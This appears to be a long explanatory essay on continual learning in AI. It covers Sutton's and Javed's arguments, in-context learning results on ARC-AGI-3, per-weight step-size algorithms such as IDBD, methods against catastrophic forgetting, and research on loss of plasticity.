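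When Patel wrote about the Sutton interview that October, he first restated Sutton's case. Companies use most of their computing power to run models for users, and the models learn nothing from it. If the bitter lesson is about using computation effectively, this is a huge waste. But Patel thought engineers might be able to add continual learning to a language model without starting again. They could give a model a tool for fine-tuning its own weights and use reinforcement learning to reward it for using the tool well. He said he was "genuinely agnostic" about whether this would work. His researcher friends had told him that the most obvious version, training a model on everything it observes, does not work well in practice.

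By August 2026 Patel was more certain that notes were not enough. He asks the reader to imagine a line of students who have never played the saxophone. The first tries to play, writes down what she has learned and leaves. The next reads her notes and tries, and so on. Patel argues that however long the line is, no set of notes will let a beginner play well on the first attempt, and he expects the same of many skills AI systems will need at work.

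The saxophone story suits Javed's argument because playing is a skill that people can't easily write down. But it is more persuasive against written notes than against context in general. The students can pass on only words, while a model could have a complete record of its predecessor's practice, with every fingering and the sound it produced. Whether a model could play well from such a record would have to be tested.

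The labs are training models in advance to use web browsers or build financial models in Excel. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) also argues that this would be pointless if the labs were close to a system that learns like a person, because such a system could pick up these skills on the job. But the labs might do it even then. A firm that could copy its best-trained employee at no cost would train that employee very thoroughly, even if each copy could also learn quickly.

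In *Animals vs Ghosts*, an October 2025 essay responding to the same interview, Karpathy took up Sutton's comparison with animals and accepted that language models are nothing like them. He called the models ghosts, imperfect replicas of humanity distilled from its documents, and suggested that they might be to animals what planes are to birds. If so, an animal's need to keep learning is weak evidence that a language model needs to. Karpathy still thought present models weren't good enough. He told Patel that month that agents couldn't remember what people told them, and counted this among the reasons that useful ones would take about a decade.

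When Huang asked Sutton in the Sequoia interview how much he took from babies and animals, he said that nature was an inspiration to him and not a constraint, so he does not require AI to work as animals do. His answer does not refute Karpathy's main point. It also means that Sutton's case depends more on the big world hypothesis than on the comparison with animals such as squirrels, since the world is just as large for a ghost as for an animal.

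### Games that have to be learned while playing

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can learn something new without changing its weights. It is a set of simple two-dimensional games, each with several levels and no instructions. A player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by playing. The organizer, ARC Prize, tested the games on about 500 members of the public, who could solve all of them. It scores AI systems on how few actions they need compared with those people.

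Early in 2026, frontier models could barely play. Noqta (2026) reports scores of 0.37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.26% for GPT-5.4 and 0.25% for Claude Opus 4.6. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. Anyone who thought a frozen model cannot learn from experience could have cited these figures.

But part of the failure was in the test setup. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again from a list of its moves and some brief notes. When the record passed 175,000 characters, the software also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI ran the same model but kept its reasoning and summarized older material instead of deleting it, a technique called compaction. On the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced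 a sixth as much text. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it used one standard setup without any company's special settings to keep comparisons fair.

ARC Prize has since begun to report scores for two setups, which it calls standard and adapted. In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward while it plays a game. The adapted setup uses the context features that the model's maker designed, including retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on the adapted one. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on the adapted one, according to the ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

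| Model | Games | With less of its past kept | With more of its past kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Official score | 70.3% | 100% |

The weights are the same across each row. GPT-6 Astra's results at different levels of reasoning effort also show how much its memory mattered. On the standard setup, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed before each action. On the adapted setup, it scored at least 96.7% at every level, even with reasoning switched off. A likely explanation, which OpenAI gave for the earlier model, is that a model that can't remember its earlier understanding of the game needs a lot of reasoning to recover it.

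GPT-6 Astra also learned quickly. On the adapted setup, at its highest reasoning level, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead of machines in this kind of efficiency. Sutton told Patel in 2025 that a language model does not adjust when something unexpected happens, but that is no longer a reasonable description over a span as long as one of these games.

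Other companies' models have caught up too. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2. Strands Agents used its own agent software with the older Claude Opus 5 and reported 99.95%, against an official score of 30.16%. This fits the same pattern, though the company had an interest in the result because it makes the software.

Still, these games suit context unusually well. Their rules are fixed and their goals are definite, and ARC Prize itself says they lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. What a player learns is also easy to write down, unlike how to play the saxophone. GPT-6 Astra invented a compact shorthand for its notes, one of which recorded the turn number, the player's position, the direction it was facing and that it was carrying nothing.

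The experiment in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) is close to Patel's line of students. An agent using GPT-5.6 completed all 183 levels of the public games and wrote manuals as it went. The smaller Gemini 3.7 Flash then learned from those manuals and scored 96.42. So one player's notes can make the next player good at these games. But the manuals covered the same games that Gemini played, and a walkthrough for one puzzle is much easier to write than advice that helps with a different one.

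The rise from under 1% to 100% also required new weights. Better setups explain part of it, but the score with the standard setup still rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol in July to 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November. OpenAI had trained new models in between, and they were better at learning in context. Javed could fairly say that this more general kind of learning still happened in the weights. Lambert could answer that it happened at OpenAI, before release, and that every user benefited.

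### Work that lasts longer than a game

A job goes on for months, but a model's context fills up much sooner. Jerry Tworek and Rohan Anil, who founded the startup Core Automation after leading research at OpenAI and Google, argue that learning in context soon reaches its limit. Sequoia Capital's notes on their interview give the example of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which has to compact its context after about 20 minutes. The compacted summary can leave out a detail that matters a week later. OpenAI says a model can also perform slightly worse when its context is nearly full.

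In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. The shop's history was too long for the context, so the model had a tool for keeping notes. It offered Anthropic staff a discount until an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers were Anthropic staff. The model then announced a plan to get rid of discount codes but was offering them again within days, whereas a person who had learned the lesson would not have needed notes to remember it.

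Lack of memory does not explain every failure of this kind. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson, also of Andon Labs, had several models run a simulated vending-machine business over very long periods. The models forgot orders, misread delivery schedules or got stuck in useless loops, but these breakdowns had no clear connection to when the context filled up. Some came from poor judgement, which weight updates on the job might or might not have improved. Both experiments used models that are now far out of date. The newest models would probably do better, but they have the same basic limitation. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes them as having two excellent forms of memory and no route from one to the other, so whatever a model learns in context disappears with the conversation unless someone saves it.

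### What would settle it

To settle whether context can replace weight changes, someone would have to give two copies of one model the same job for several months. Both would have the best available notes, retrieval and compaction, but only the second would update its weights from its own work. Both would need the same amount of computing, since rereading notes all day also uses a lot of it. The job should involve things that are hard to write down, such as an editor's sense of what a particular magazine would print. The tests should use new assignments, so that neither copy could score well by looking up an old answer. The testers would also have to check that the second copy hadn't lost abilities it had at the start.

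If the first copy kept up with the second throughout, Sutton and Javed's third premise, that new context is not enough, would be false for that kind of work. If the first copy levelled off while the second kept improving, the premise would hold, and the size of the gap would show whether a private set of weights was worth the cost. A narrow gap would favour Engram's approach, in which most knowledge stays outside the model and a small adapter holds the rest.

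The experiment needs a third competitor, the newest frozen model, because customers can wait for it instead. Biderman concedes that someone who spent all day improving a model's context would currently do better to wait for the next model. Between July and November 2026, the score available to OpenAI's customers on ARC-AGI-3's standard setup rose from 7.8% to 70.3% without any effort on their part. A copy that has learned on the job for six months therefore also has to beat the newest frozen model after that model has spent an afternoon reading the copy's notes.

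## Can separate step sizes stop a network from forgetting?

A copy of an AI model that has learned on the job for six months is not much use if that learning has erased what it knew on its first day. Sutton's main protection against this is to give every weight its own step size, so that "some will move fast, some will move slow", as he said in the Sequoia Capital interview.

A network with two weights shows why this could work. Suppose it predicts how long a courier's regular trip will take. Its first input is always 1, and its second is 1 if it is raining and 0 if it isn't. The weights start at (2, 0), so the network predicts 2 minutes in any weather, which is correct for dry trips. The first wet trip takes 5 minutes. The input is (1, 1) and the error is 3. With a step size of 0.5 for both weights, each rises by 0.5 × 3 × 1 = 1.5, and the weights become (3.5, 1.5). The network now predicts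 wet trips correctly, but it predicts 3.5 minutes for a dry trip, which is 1.5 minutes too long.

With step sizes of 0.01 and 0.99, the weights rise by 0.03 and 2.97 instead, to (2.03, 2.97). The wet prediction is again 5, but the dry prediction is 2.03, off by only 0.03. Both updates add a total of 3 to the weights, but this one puts nearly all of it into a weight that dry trips don't use.

A large batch hides this problem only when its examples are varied. In the delivery example, any dry trips in the batch keep pulling the first weight back to its old value. In a week of rain, a batch of 100 wet trips averages out to exactly the same update as one wet trip, and the dry prediction is wrong by 1.5 minutes again. Cursor's many users keep its batches varied, but a single stream of experience can have the same weather for days.

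Making one shared step size very small isn't enough either. In *Optimal Explicit and Implicit Regularization Strengths in High-Dimensional Continual Linear Regression*, Karpel and Soudry (2026) prove that when a linear learner meets a series of tasks of the same general kind, the best fixed step size shrinks roughly in proportion to ln T / T, where T is the number of tasks. It falls by a factor of almost seven between 100 tasks and 1,000. A learner with a single step size therefore has to learn less from each task the longer it is meant to run.

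However, 0.01 and 0.99 were good step sizes only because rain was what mattered. Suppose the courier gets a slower bike and dry trips start taking 5 minutes. With a step size of 0.01 on the first weight, the network would need 69 dry trips to halve its error. A person or an algorithm has to work out which weights should have large step sizes.

### How a network can learn its step sizes

Sutton published such an algorithm, Incremental Delta-Bar-Delta or IDBD, in *Adapting Bias by Gradient Descent* (1992). It is for linear networks like the courier's, with no inner layers. For each weight w, with input x, the program stores two extra numbers. One is β, the logarithm of the weight's step size. The other is h, a fading sum of the weight's recent updates. A single setting, θ, controls how fast the step sizes themselves change. For every new example, the program does the following:

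1. Predict: multiply each input by its weight and add up the results.
2. Compute the error: δ = target − prediction.
3. For each weight, adjust the logarithm of the step size: β ← β + θ × δ × x × h.
4. Convert it into a step size: α = e^β.
5. Update the weight: w ← w + α × δ × x.
6. Update the fading sum: h ← h × (1 − α × x²) + α × δ × x, replacing the bracket with zero if it is negative.

Line 5 is the ordinary update from the delivery example. The new idea is in line 3, where δ × x is the direction in which the latest error pushes the weight and h is the direction in which recent errors have pushed it. If the two agree, their product is positive and the step size grows, because the earlier steps were too short. If they conflict, the step size shrinks, because the earlier steps went too far. If the input is zero, nothing changes. Using logarithms keeps every step size positive and changes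 it by a factor instead of a fixed amount.

Suppose the courier has a wet trip, then a dry one, then another wet one. Both step sizes start at 0.5, and θ is 0.1.

| Trip | Error | Step size of first weight | Step size of rain weight | Weights after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet | 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | (3.50, 1.50) |
| Dry | −1.5 | 0.40 | 0.50 | (2.90, 1.50) |
| Wet | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.55 | (3.14, 1.83) |

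On the first trip h is zero, so the step sizes don't change, and afterwards h is 1.5 for both weights. The dry trip then gives an error of −1.5. For the first weight, β changes by 0.1 × −1.5 × 1 × 1.5 = −0.225, which cuts its step size from 0.5 to 0.40. The rain weight's input is zero, so its step size doesn't change. On the second wet trip, the rain weight increases again, and because this change is in the same direction as the last one, its step size rises to 0.55. The first weight's h has fallen to 0.30 by then, so its step size barely changes. If the weather keeps alternating, the step sizes on the fifth trip are 0.38 for the first weight and 0.57 for the rain weight.

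The step sizes are moving the right way, but they are still far from 0.01 and 0.99. IDBD needs a long history to tell weights apart, and that history has to include cases where their updates differ. The first weight's step size fell because a dry trip exposed the damage. If it had rained every day, both weights would have had identical updates, and IDBD could not have distinguished them. So IDBD learns to protect knowledge that is tested repeatedly. In this toy network, knowledge that goes untested for months is safe if its inputs are zero in the meantime, as the rain weight's input is during a drought. That is much less likely in a deep network, where many skills share the same units.

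Sutton describes the procedure as a form of cross-validation, the usual way of checking a model on data it has not learned from. The procedure tests the recent updates on each new example before the model learns from it. He has kept the idea for more than thirty years. In the outline of his Oak design that Amii, an AI institute in Alberta, published in August 2025, online cross-validation sets the step size of every weight.

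### What Adam does with its step sizes

Sutton says every weight should have its own step size. In a literal sense, most deep-learning programs already do this with an algorithm called Adam, which divides each weight's update by a running average of the size of its gradients. A weight's gradient is how much the error would change if the weight changed slightly. If one weight's gradients are typically around 10 and another's around 0.1, Adam gives the second a step size 100 times larger, so the two move at about the same pace. This makes training more stable, but the step sizes don't depend on whether changing a weight will improve later predictions.

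Degris, Javed, Sutton and colleagues show the difference in *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning* (2024). Their main test has 20 inputs. Fifteen are irrelevant, so their correct weights are always zero. The other five have correct weights of +1 or −1, and every 20 examples one of them flips. A good learner should keep adjusting only those five weights. Over 200,000 examples, IDBD did as well as a program that the researchers had set up to ignore the irrelevant inputs. Adam did slightly worse than plain updates with one fixed step size. All 20 inputs vary by the same amount and share the same error, so their gradients are about the same size and Adam gives them all the same step size.

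In a second test, the learner tracks a single number that drifts at random, using noisy observations. The best step size is larger when the number drifts faster. It is about 0.10 when the typical drift per example is a tenth the size of the noise, and about 0.91 when the drift is three times the size of the noise. Faster drift also makes the errors larger. RMSProp, which is roughly Adam without its smoothing of successive updates, responds to larger errors by dividing by a larger number, so it reduces the step size when it should increase it. IDBD kept its step size close to the best value.

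Both tests are tiny, and they measure how well a learner follows a changing target, not whether it can still do something it learned long ago and hasn't needed since. Degris and colleagues also acknowledge IDBD's weaknesses. When they changed the size of the target weights from 0.1 to 10, the best value of θ shifted by five orders of magnitude, which would make the algorithm hard to use in a deep network, where gradients vary widely. They call practical step-size optimization for continual learning in deep networks "still an open research question". Sutton and Javed co-wrote that paper in 2024, two and a half years before Sutton called forgetting "totally curable".

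*Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes another problem with IDBD. The standard version settles on the wrong step size when the agent can store only a limited amount of information, while a version that accounts for the limit finds the right one. If the big world hypothesis is right that the world is always bigger than the agent, every agent has such a limit.

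### Step sizes in deeper networks

The same Alberta group has tried to extend the method to modern networks. *MetaOptimize* (Sharifnassab, Salehkaleybar and Sutton, 2024) presents a general version that includes IDBD as a special case. It adjusts step sizes to reduce the sum of all later errors, giving distant ones less weight. Since future errors can't be computed in advance, the program estimates at each moment how past changes to the step sizes contributed to the present error. An exact calculation would take far too much computation for a large network, so the experiments use approximations.

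On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, every version of MetaOptimize the researchers tried beat the best fixed step size, even though each version started with step sizes that were far too small. The researchers also trained a language model with 15 million weights on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. MetaOptimize did better there than four other automatic methods and worse only than a schedule of step sizes carefully tuned by hand. MetaOptimize added 13% to the time per update.

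These results are good news for anyone who wants to avoid tuning step sizes, but they aren't evidence about forgetting. The language model had one step size for all 15 million weights. In some of the image experiments, each block of layers had its own step size, but on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, this was no better than using a single one. All the training also used fixed data in ordinary batches of 100 to 256 examples, so there was little old knowledge to protect. Sharifnassab and colleagues say step-size optimization is mainly for continual learning, but they leave that to future work.

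A more recent relative of IDBD does learn from a changing stream. *Learning to Forget* (Ramesh, Lewandowski and Schmidhuber, 2026) introduces FADE, which uses the same mathematics to learn a rate of decay for each weight. Decay shrinks a weight slightly towards zero at every update, gradually erasing what it has stored. FADE learns to erase some weights quickly and others hardly at all. On the test with 20 inputs, a learner that always predicted zero would have an average squared error of 5. Plain updates had an error of 3.63, IDBD 1.49, and IDBD with FADE 1.25. The improvement from adding FADE suggests that a learner benefits from setting how fast it forgets separately from how fast it learns.

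Ramesh and colleagues then tried FADE on a network with two inner layers of 300 and 150 units that had to recognize handwritten letters and digits one image at a time. Every 2,500 images, they shuffled the labels, so a picture of an A might count as a G. Over 2,000 shuffles the network averaged 80.7% accuracy, against 61.2% for the best earlier method. But they applied FADE only to the last layer, because the derivation holds only for a linear network. (Javed did much the same with learned step sizes in his 2024 algorithm SwiftTD.) A well-chosen fixed rate of decay on the last layer scored 80.1%, so most of the gain came from letting only that layer forget. Learning the rates mainly saved the researchers from finding a good one by trial and error.

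The task also rewards forgetting, because the old labels are useless after every shuffle. It fairly tests whether a network can adapt to change, but a network could do very well on it without retaining anything it learned earlier.

### Why Javed would start again from scratch

In the meta-learning research of 2016 to 2018 that Javed mentioned, researchers typically trained the learning procedure in advance on a large collection of practice problems. *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* (2020) cites a well-known example from 2016, in which one neural network learned, over many separate training runs, how to update the weights of another. IDBD instead adjusts its step sizes as it learns, during a single run.

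Javed's early work also relied on practice problems. In *Meta-Learning Representations for Continual Learning*, Javed and White (2019) split a network into six layers that turn the input into features and two layers that make predictions from those features. In each round of training, they chose ten sine waves and had the last two layers learn them one after another in 400 updates. They then measured the error on all ten and used backpropagation through the whole sequence of updates to change the features, so that learning the same waves again would cause less forgetting.

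The researchers tested the network on waves it had never seen. It predicted the tenth wave well and the earlier ones badly when it used features from ordinary training, which is an example of catastrophic forgetting, but it remained fairly accurate on all ten when its features had been trained to resist forgetting. They also used sequences of 200 handwritten characters, with five images of each, and found that simple updates on features trained this way could compete with methods that replay old data.

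This method reduces the overlap between old and new knowledge, whereas step-size optimization would leave the overlap in place and slow down changes to the shared weights. It produced sparse features, in which each input activates only a few units, although Javed and White did not set out to produce them. As a result, an update for one input doesn't change most of what the network has learned about other inputs.

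The method has limits. It needs a supply of similar practice problems. Backpropagating through all 1,000 updates for the handwritten characters took too much computation, so the researchers backpropagated through five at a time. Once the practice was over, the features no longer changed, so most of the network was frozen.

His 2019 results also help explain why he doubts that anyone could just add the new algorithms to an existing model. He says this is because the algorithms have to learn how to learn alongside everything else, and the courier's step sizes show how much experience that can take. The features matter too. If dry and wet trips had used both of the courier's weights in the same proportions, no choice of step sizes could have corrected the wet prediction without spoiling the dry one. Ordinary pretraining, with its large mixed batches, puts little pressure on a network to keep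 different pieces of knowledge in different weights. A model that has never had to learn from one example at a time may therefore be unable to store a new example without disrupting what it already knows.

That is a reasonable guess, but it does not prove that every existing model has to be thrown away. Other researchers have reduced forgetting in models that were already trained.

### Protecting, replaying and updating less

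In 2017, researchers at DeepMind introduced one of the best-known alternatives, elastic weight consolidation. After a network has learned a task, the program estimates how important each weight is to that task. During later training, it adds a penalty for moving important weights away from their old values. For the courier's dry trips, the first weight is important and the rain weight is irrelevant. With the penalty, training on wet trips leads to (2, 3), which is correct in both kinds of weather. Because the estimate comes from the old task's data, the program doesn't have to wait for the damage to show up later, as it would with IDBD. But the method in its original form requires identifying when one task ends and the next begins, which is rarely clear in a stream of experience.

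Replay is popular and works well, though Oak Lab has ruled it out. It works because old examples give every batch the variety that protected the dry prediction. However, the learner has to rehearse more and more old examples as its experience grows.

Sparse updates are closer to what Sutton has in mind. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, tested them at Meta on a language model with 1.3 billion weights. (The first author is Jessy Lin, now of Engram.) They replaced part of one of the model's 22 layers with a memory of a million slots, of which each token uses only a few dozen at a time. When the model learns a new fact, the program changes only the 500 slots that are most specific to that fact. To find them, it multiplies a slot's share of the current use by

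log( / (background batches that used the slot + 1)).

The background is 1,000 batches of general text. A slot that every batch used probably does something general, such as grammar, so it scores log(1,001/1,001) = 0, however heavily it is used now. A slot that only nine batches used has its share multiplied by log(1,001/10), or about 4.6.

The researchers taught the model 1,000 trivia facts, one at a time, and then tested it on questions from a different set that it could previously answer. Its score on these old questions dropped by 89% after ordinary training of all the weights, 71% with LoRA adapters, and 11% with sparse updates. With sparse updates, the model also learned the new facts at least as well.

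In effect, this method gives nearly every weight a step size of zero and chooses the exceptions again for each batch. It is the best evidence so far from a language model of realistic scale for Sutton's intuition that most weights should stay fixed when something new arrives. Lin and colleagues also found that the model forgot less when they replaced Adam with plain updates, and they suspect that Adam's separate step sizes interact badly with sparse updates. However, the method chose the weights with a fixed counting rule, so the network did not learn which ones to protect.

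An 11% loss is also less reassuring for a model that is supposed to learn for years. If the model lost another 11% of its remaining score with each further thousand facts, it would have less than a third of its original score after ten thousand. The loss might level off, but the experiment was too short to show whether it would.

Sparse memory can be added to an existing model, whereas Javed's algorithms require a new foundation model. Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, added it to the half-billion-weight version of Qwen 2.5. They replaced parts of three layers, which damaged the model, and repaired it with a short round of general training. The model then learned new facts with little loss elsewhere, while training all the weights made it worse at mathematics. However, the best rule for choosing memory slots depended on the material, which a continual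 learner wouldn't know in advance.

### Forgetting less by practising

The largest models in these experiments forgot very little when trained by reinforcement learning, even without special step sizes. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared two common ways to teach a trained model something new. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and receives a reward of 1 for a correct one and 0 otherwise. The researchers taught mathematics, chemistry and the use of software tools to a language model with 3 billion weights, and taught a robot model with 7 billion weights to pick up a can. They trained dozens of versions with each method and compared versions that had learned the new task equally well. The models trained by reinforcement learning kept their old abilities almost intact, while those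 trained by imitation improved at the new task only by getting much worse at others.

To find out why, the researchers built a small network to classify handwritten digits as odd or even. Its output was a digit, and any even digit counted as correct for an even number. Suppose that, when shown a 4, the network outputs 4 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1. Both answers are correct, so reinforcement learning leaves these probabilities unchanged. But if the example answers happen to use 0 for every even number, imitation might reverse the two probabilities, which would change the network's behaviour without making it more accurate. KL divergence, the standard measure of such a change, is zero in the first case and about 1.76 in the second.

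KL divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in this small network and 71% in the language models. The researchers also worked out which example answers would change the small network's behaviour least, and training it to imitate those answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. So staying close to the original behaviour protected the old knowledge, and a model that practises on its own answers tends to stay close.

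Shenfeld and colleagues found that the total distance the weights moved accounted for only 34% of the variation in forgetting. This doesn't refute Sutton's claim, which is about which weights move. The courier's two updates moved the weights by the same total of 3, but one did fifty times as much damage as the other. A second result is harder to reconcile with his claim. When Shenfeld and colleagues scaled each weight's movement by its importance for the old task, much as elastic weight consolidation does, it still accounted for only 58% of the variation. Knowing which weights matter helps, but in a network with inner layers it seems to miss much of what causes forgetting.

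The finding also supports the view that present methods may be good enough. Cursor already updates its models by reinforcement learning, which this research suggests causes less forgetting. But each model in the study learned only one new task, and Shenfeld and colleagues say they do not know whether the pattern holds for the largest models. Reinforcement learning also can't easily teach a model that the bridge is shut if the model would never guess it.

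### Ten per cent after a hundred tasks

Google has also tried letting some parts of a network change faster than others. *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) describes a model called Hope, whose memories update at a range of frequencies. As in the courier's network, the fast parts can learn new things while the slow parts keep old ones. But Hope assigns update frequencies to whole modules, whereas Sutton wants a learned step size for each weight. Behrouz and Mirrokni say the approach can "mitigate or even completely avoid" catastrophic forgetting. But the results they highlight are for predicting text and finding a fact hidden in a long document, and a model can do both well without remembering anything from the document afterward.

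The most recent measurements still show forgetting. *STABLE* (November 2026) describes a method that controls how far a model drifts while it learns. After 100 image-recognition tasks in a row, the model averaged about 73% accuracy and had lost about ten percentage points on earlier tasks. Changing one of the method's main settings by a factor of 60 hardly affected these results, so the remaining forgetting wasn't just due to a poor choice of that setting.

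Even low figures for forgetting may be too optimistic, because researchers can only find the losses they test for. *CapTrack* (2026) reviews earlier studies of language models and concludes that most covered only a small fraction of the abilities that matter in real use. Many tested little besides factual knowledge. A model could pass such a test and still have become worse at following instructions or writing in Portuguese.

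### Is forgetting "totally curable"?

Sutton is best read as saying that the right algorithm would lose only what the agent needs least. He can't mean that a network could learn forever and lose nothing. Under his big world hypothesis, there is always more to learn than an agent can hold, so a network that never forgot anything would eventually have no room for anything new. Ramesh and colleagues built FADE on this point.

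There is little evidence for even this weaker claim in large models. Researchers have hardly tested whether the methods closest to Sutton's proposed solution prevent forgetting, and their tests in large models used other methods.

| Method | Largest network in the experiments described | Effect on old abilities |
|---|---|---|
| A learned step size for each weight (Degris and colleagues) | 20 weights, no inner layers | Not measured; the test was how well it tracked a changing target |
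| Learned step sizes, one per network or block (Sharifnassab and colleagues) | 15 million weights | Not measured; the data did not change |
| Features trained to resist forgetting (Javed and White) | Eight layers or so | Fairly accurate on all ten sine waves |
| Sparse memory (Lin and colleagues) | 1.3 billion weights | 11% drop after 1,000 facts |
| Reinforcement learning (Shenfeld and colleagues) | 7 billion weights | Almost no drop after one new task |

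Forgetting looks treatable. Lin and colleagues reduced an 89% loss to 11% with a fairly simple rule, and someone will probably improve on that. But "totally curable" goes well beyond anything Sutton and Javed have shown, and scaling from 20 weights to a billion takes more than additional computing power. Each weight in the linear network has one input and one role, but changing an early layer of a deep network alters the inputs to every later layer. A weight with a tiny step size can therefore become wrong even if it stays the same.

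Oak Lab could settle much of this with one experiment. The lab would train two language models of about a billion weights from scratch on the same text, one with Adam and the other with a learned step size for each weight. Both would then learn from a single stream, one example at a time and with no stored data, for at least a million updates. Testers would need to compare the models at equal levels of new learning, because a model can avoid forgetting by learning nothing. They would also need to test many old abilities, including some that the stream never used, because IDBD is least likely to protect those. The comparison should also include sparse memory and ordinary replay, with the same amount of computing.

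With little extra work, the testers could also shuffle the model's learned step sizes among the weights, so that the network had just as many slow weights as before but in random places. If the shuffled model forgot no more than the original at the same level of new learning, then learning which weights to protect had not helped, and Sutton's first remedy would be no better than slowing down most of the network at random. If the shuffled model forgot far more, and the original also beat sparse memory, Sutton would have a cure for forgetting, at least for a network with a billion weights over a million updates.

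## Do neural networks lose the ability to learn?

A network that kept all its old knowledge would still fail as a continual learner if it became bad at learning new things. Sutton thinks this happens under ordinary backpropagation because the randomness in a network's starting weights "gets used up", as he said in the Sequoia Capital interview. Since those weights are random, each unit begins by computing a random feature of the input. In the delivery firm's network, one unit might respond slightly to wet Mondays and another to long trips at noon. Backpropagation can strengthen a slight response, and the more varied the starting features are, the more likely one of them is to be close to what a task needs. But the weights are randomized only at the start. If the firm starts delivering on Sundays after years of training, the network may have no spare unit left that responds even slightly to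 Sundays.

### Two thousand pairs of photographs

The main evidence is in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), a *Nature* paper by Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues that Sutton co-wrote. The researchers turned the 1,000 classes of photographs in ImageNet into a long series of small tasks. In each task, a network had to learn to tell two classes apart, such as cats and houses. The researchers trained it on 1,200 pictures, going through them 250 times, and then tested it on 200 new ones. They chose each task's pair of classes at random from 499,500 possible pairs, so later tasks were on average no harder than early ones.

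On early tasks, the network got up to 88% of the test pictures right. By the 2,000th task, it did much worse at every step size the researchers tried. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), an earlier version of the work, reports a fall from 89% to 77%. That is about what a linear network scores, so by then the deep network's inner layers were adding almost nothing to its accuracy.

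Forgetting can't explain this fall, because each score covers only the two classes the network has just been trained on. If the network had forgotten everything and returned to random weights, it would have scored about as well as it did at the start, so its earlier training was making it worse at learning new classes.

The researchers also used CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, and a larger, standard 18-layer network. They started with five classes and added five more at a time, training the network for 200 passes through the data after each of the 19 additions. The old classes stayed in the training data, so the network should not have forgotten them. Because 100 classes are harder to tell apart than five, accuracy could fall even if the network still learned as well as before. At each stage, Dohare and colleagues therefore compared it with a new network trained from scratch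 on the same classes. Up to 40 classes, the continually trained network did better than the new one. It then fell behind, and with all 100 classes it was 5% less accurate.

Their third test used reinforcement learning. A simulated robot shaped like an ant earned reward mainly for moving forwards. It learned with PPO, a standard algorithm that companies have also used to train language models from human feedback. Every 2 million steps, the researchers changed the friction between the robot's feet and the floor, so it had to adjust how it walked. The robot did well until the first change and then got worse and worse. Better settings for the optimizer (the program that turns errors into weight updates) reduced the decline but did not stop it.

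The ant eventually failed even when the friction stayed the same. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps, then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed every time it tried to walk. Researchers typically end such experiments after 3 million steps, which may be why few had noticed the collapse. In this case forgetting was part of the problem, since the ant lost a good way of walking before it failed to learn another.

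### Inside a network that has trained for too long

To find out what had changed inside such networks, Dohare and colleagues used a problem that required less computation. They rearranged the pixels of 60,000 handwritten digits, using the same random pattern for every image, and had a network learn to read the scrambled digits. They then repeated this with the same network and a new pattern each time, for 800 tasks in total. As accuracy fell, several things changed inside the network.

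More and more units died, like the rush-hour unit in the delivery network. The researchers counted a unit as dead if it output zero for every image in a random sample of 2,000. With a step size of 0.01, up to 25% of the units were dead after 800 tasks. With the Adam optimizer, the share soon reached about 60%.

The weights also grew. Large weights can slow learning by making the error far more sensitive to some changes than to others. Suppose the error curves 1,000 times more sharply along one weight than along another. The step size has to be small enough that updates to the first weight don't overshoot further each time. A step size that brings the first weight to its best value in one update takes about 700 updates to bring the second halfway to its best value.

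Finally, units became redundant. For example, suppose a layer has two units and the network processes two trips, one in the rain and one at rush hour. In a fresh network, the first unit outputs 1 for the rainy trip and 0 for the rush-hour trip, and the second does the opposite. After long training, the first outputs 1 and 0.9 and the second outputs 0.9 and 1, so both units respond to almost the same things.

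Effective rank puts a number on this. A standard calculation breaks the table of outputs into independent patterns and finds the strength of each, known as its singular value. Dividing each strength by the total gives the patterns' shares, p, and then

effective rank = exp(−sum of p × ln p).

In the fresh layer, both patterns have strength 1, so the shares are 0.5 and 0.5 and the effective rank is 2. In the old layer, the strengths are 1.9 and 0.1, so the shares are 0.95 and 0.05 and the effective rank is 1.22. In the experiment with scrambled digits, effective rank fell as the network lost plasticity. This drop is the closest thing to a direct measurement of the network losing variety.

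*Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues, 2023) proposes a common cause for these symptoms. According to the paper, the error on a new task curves in many directions for a fresh network but in fewer as training goes on, which leaves the network fewer ways to improve. Where the error is completely flat, as it is for dead units, backpropagation has no slope to follow.

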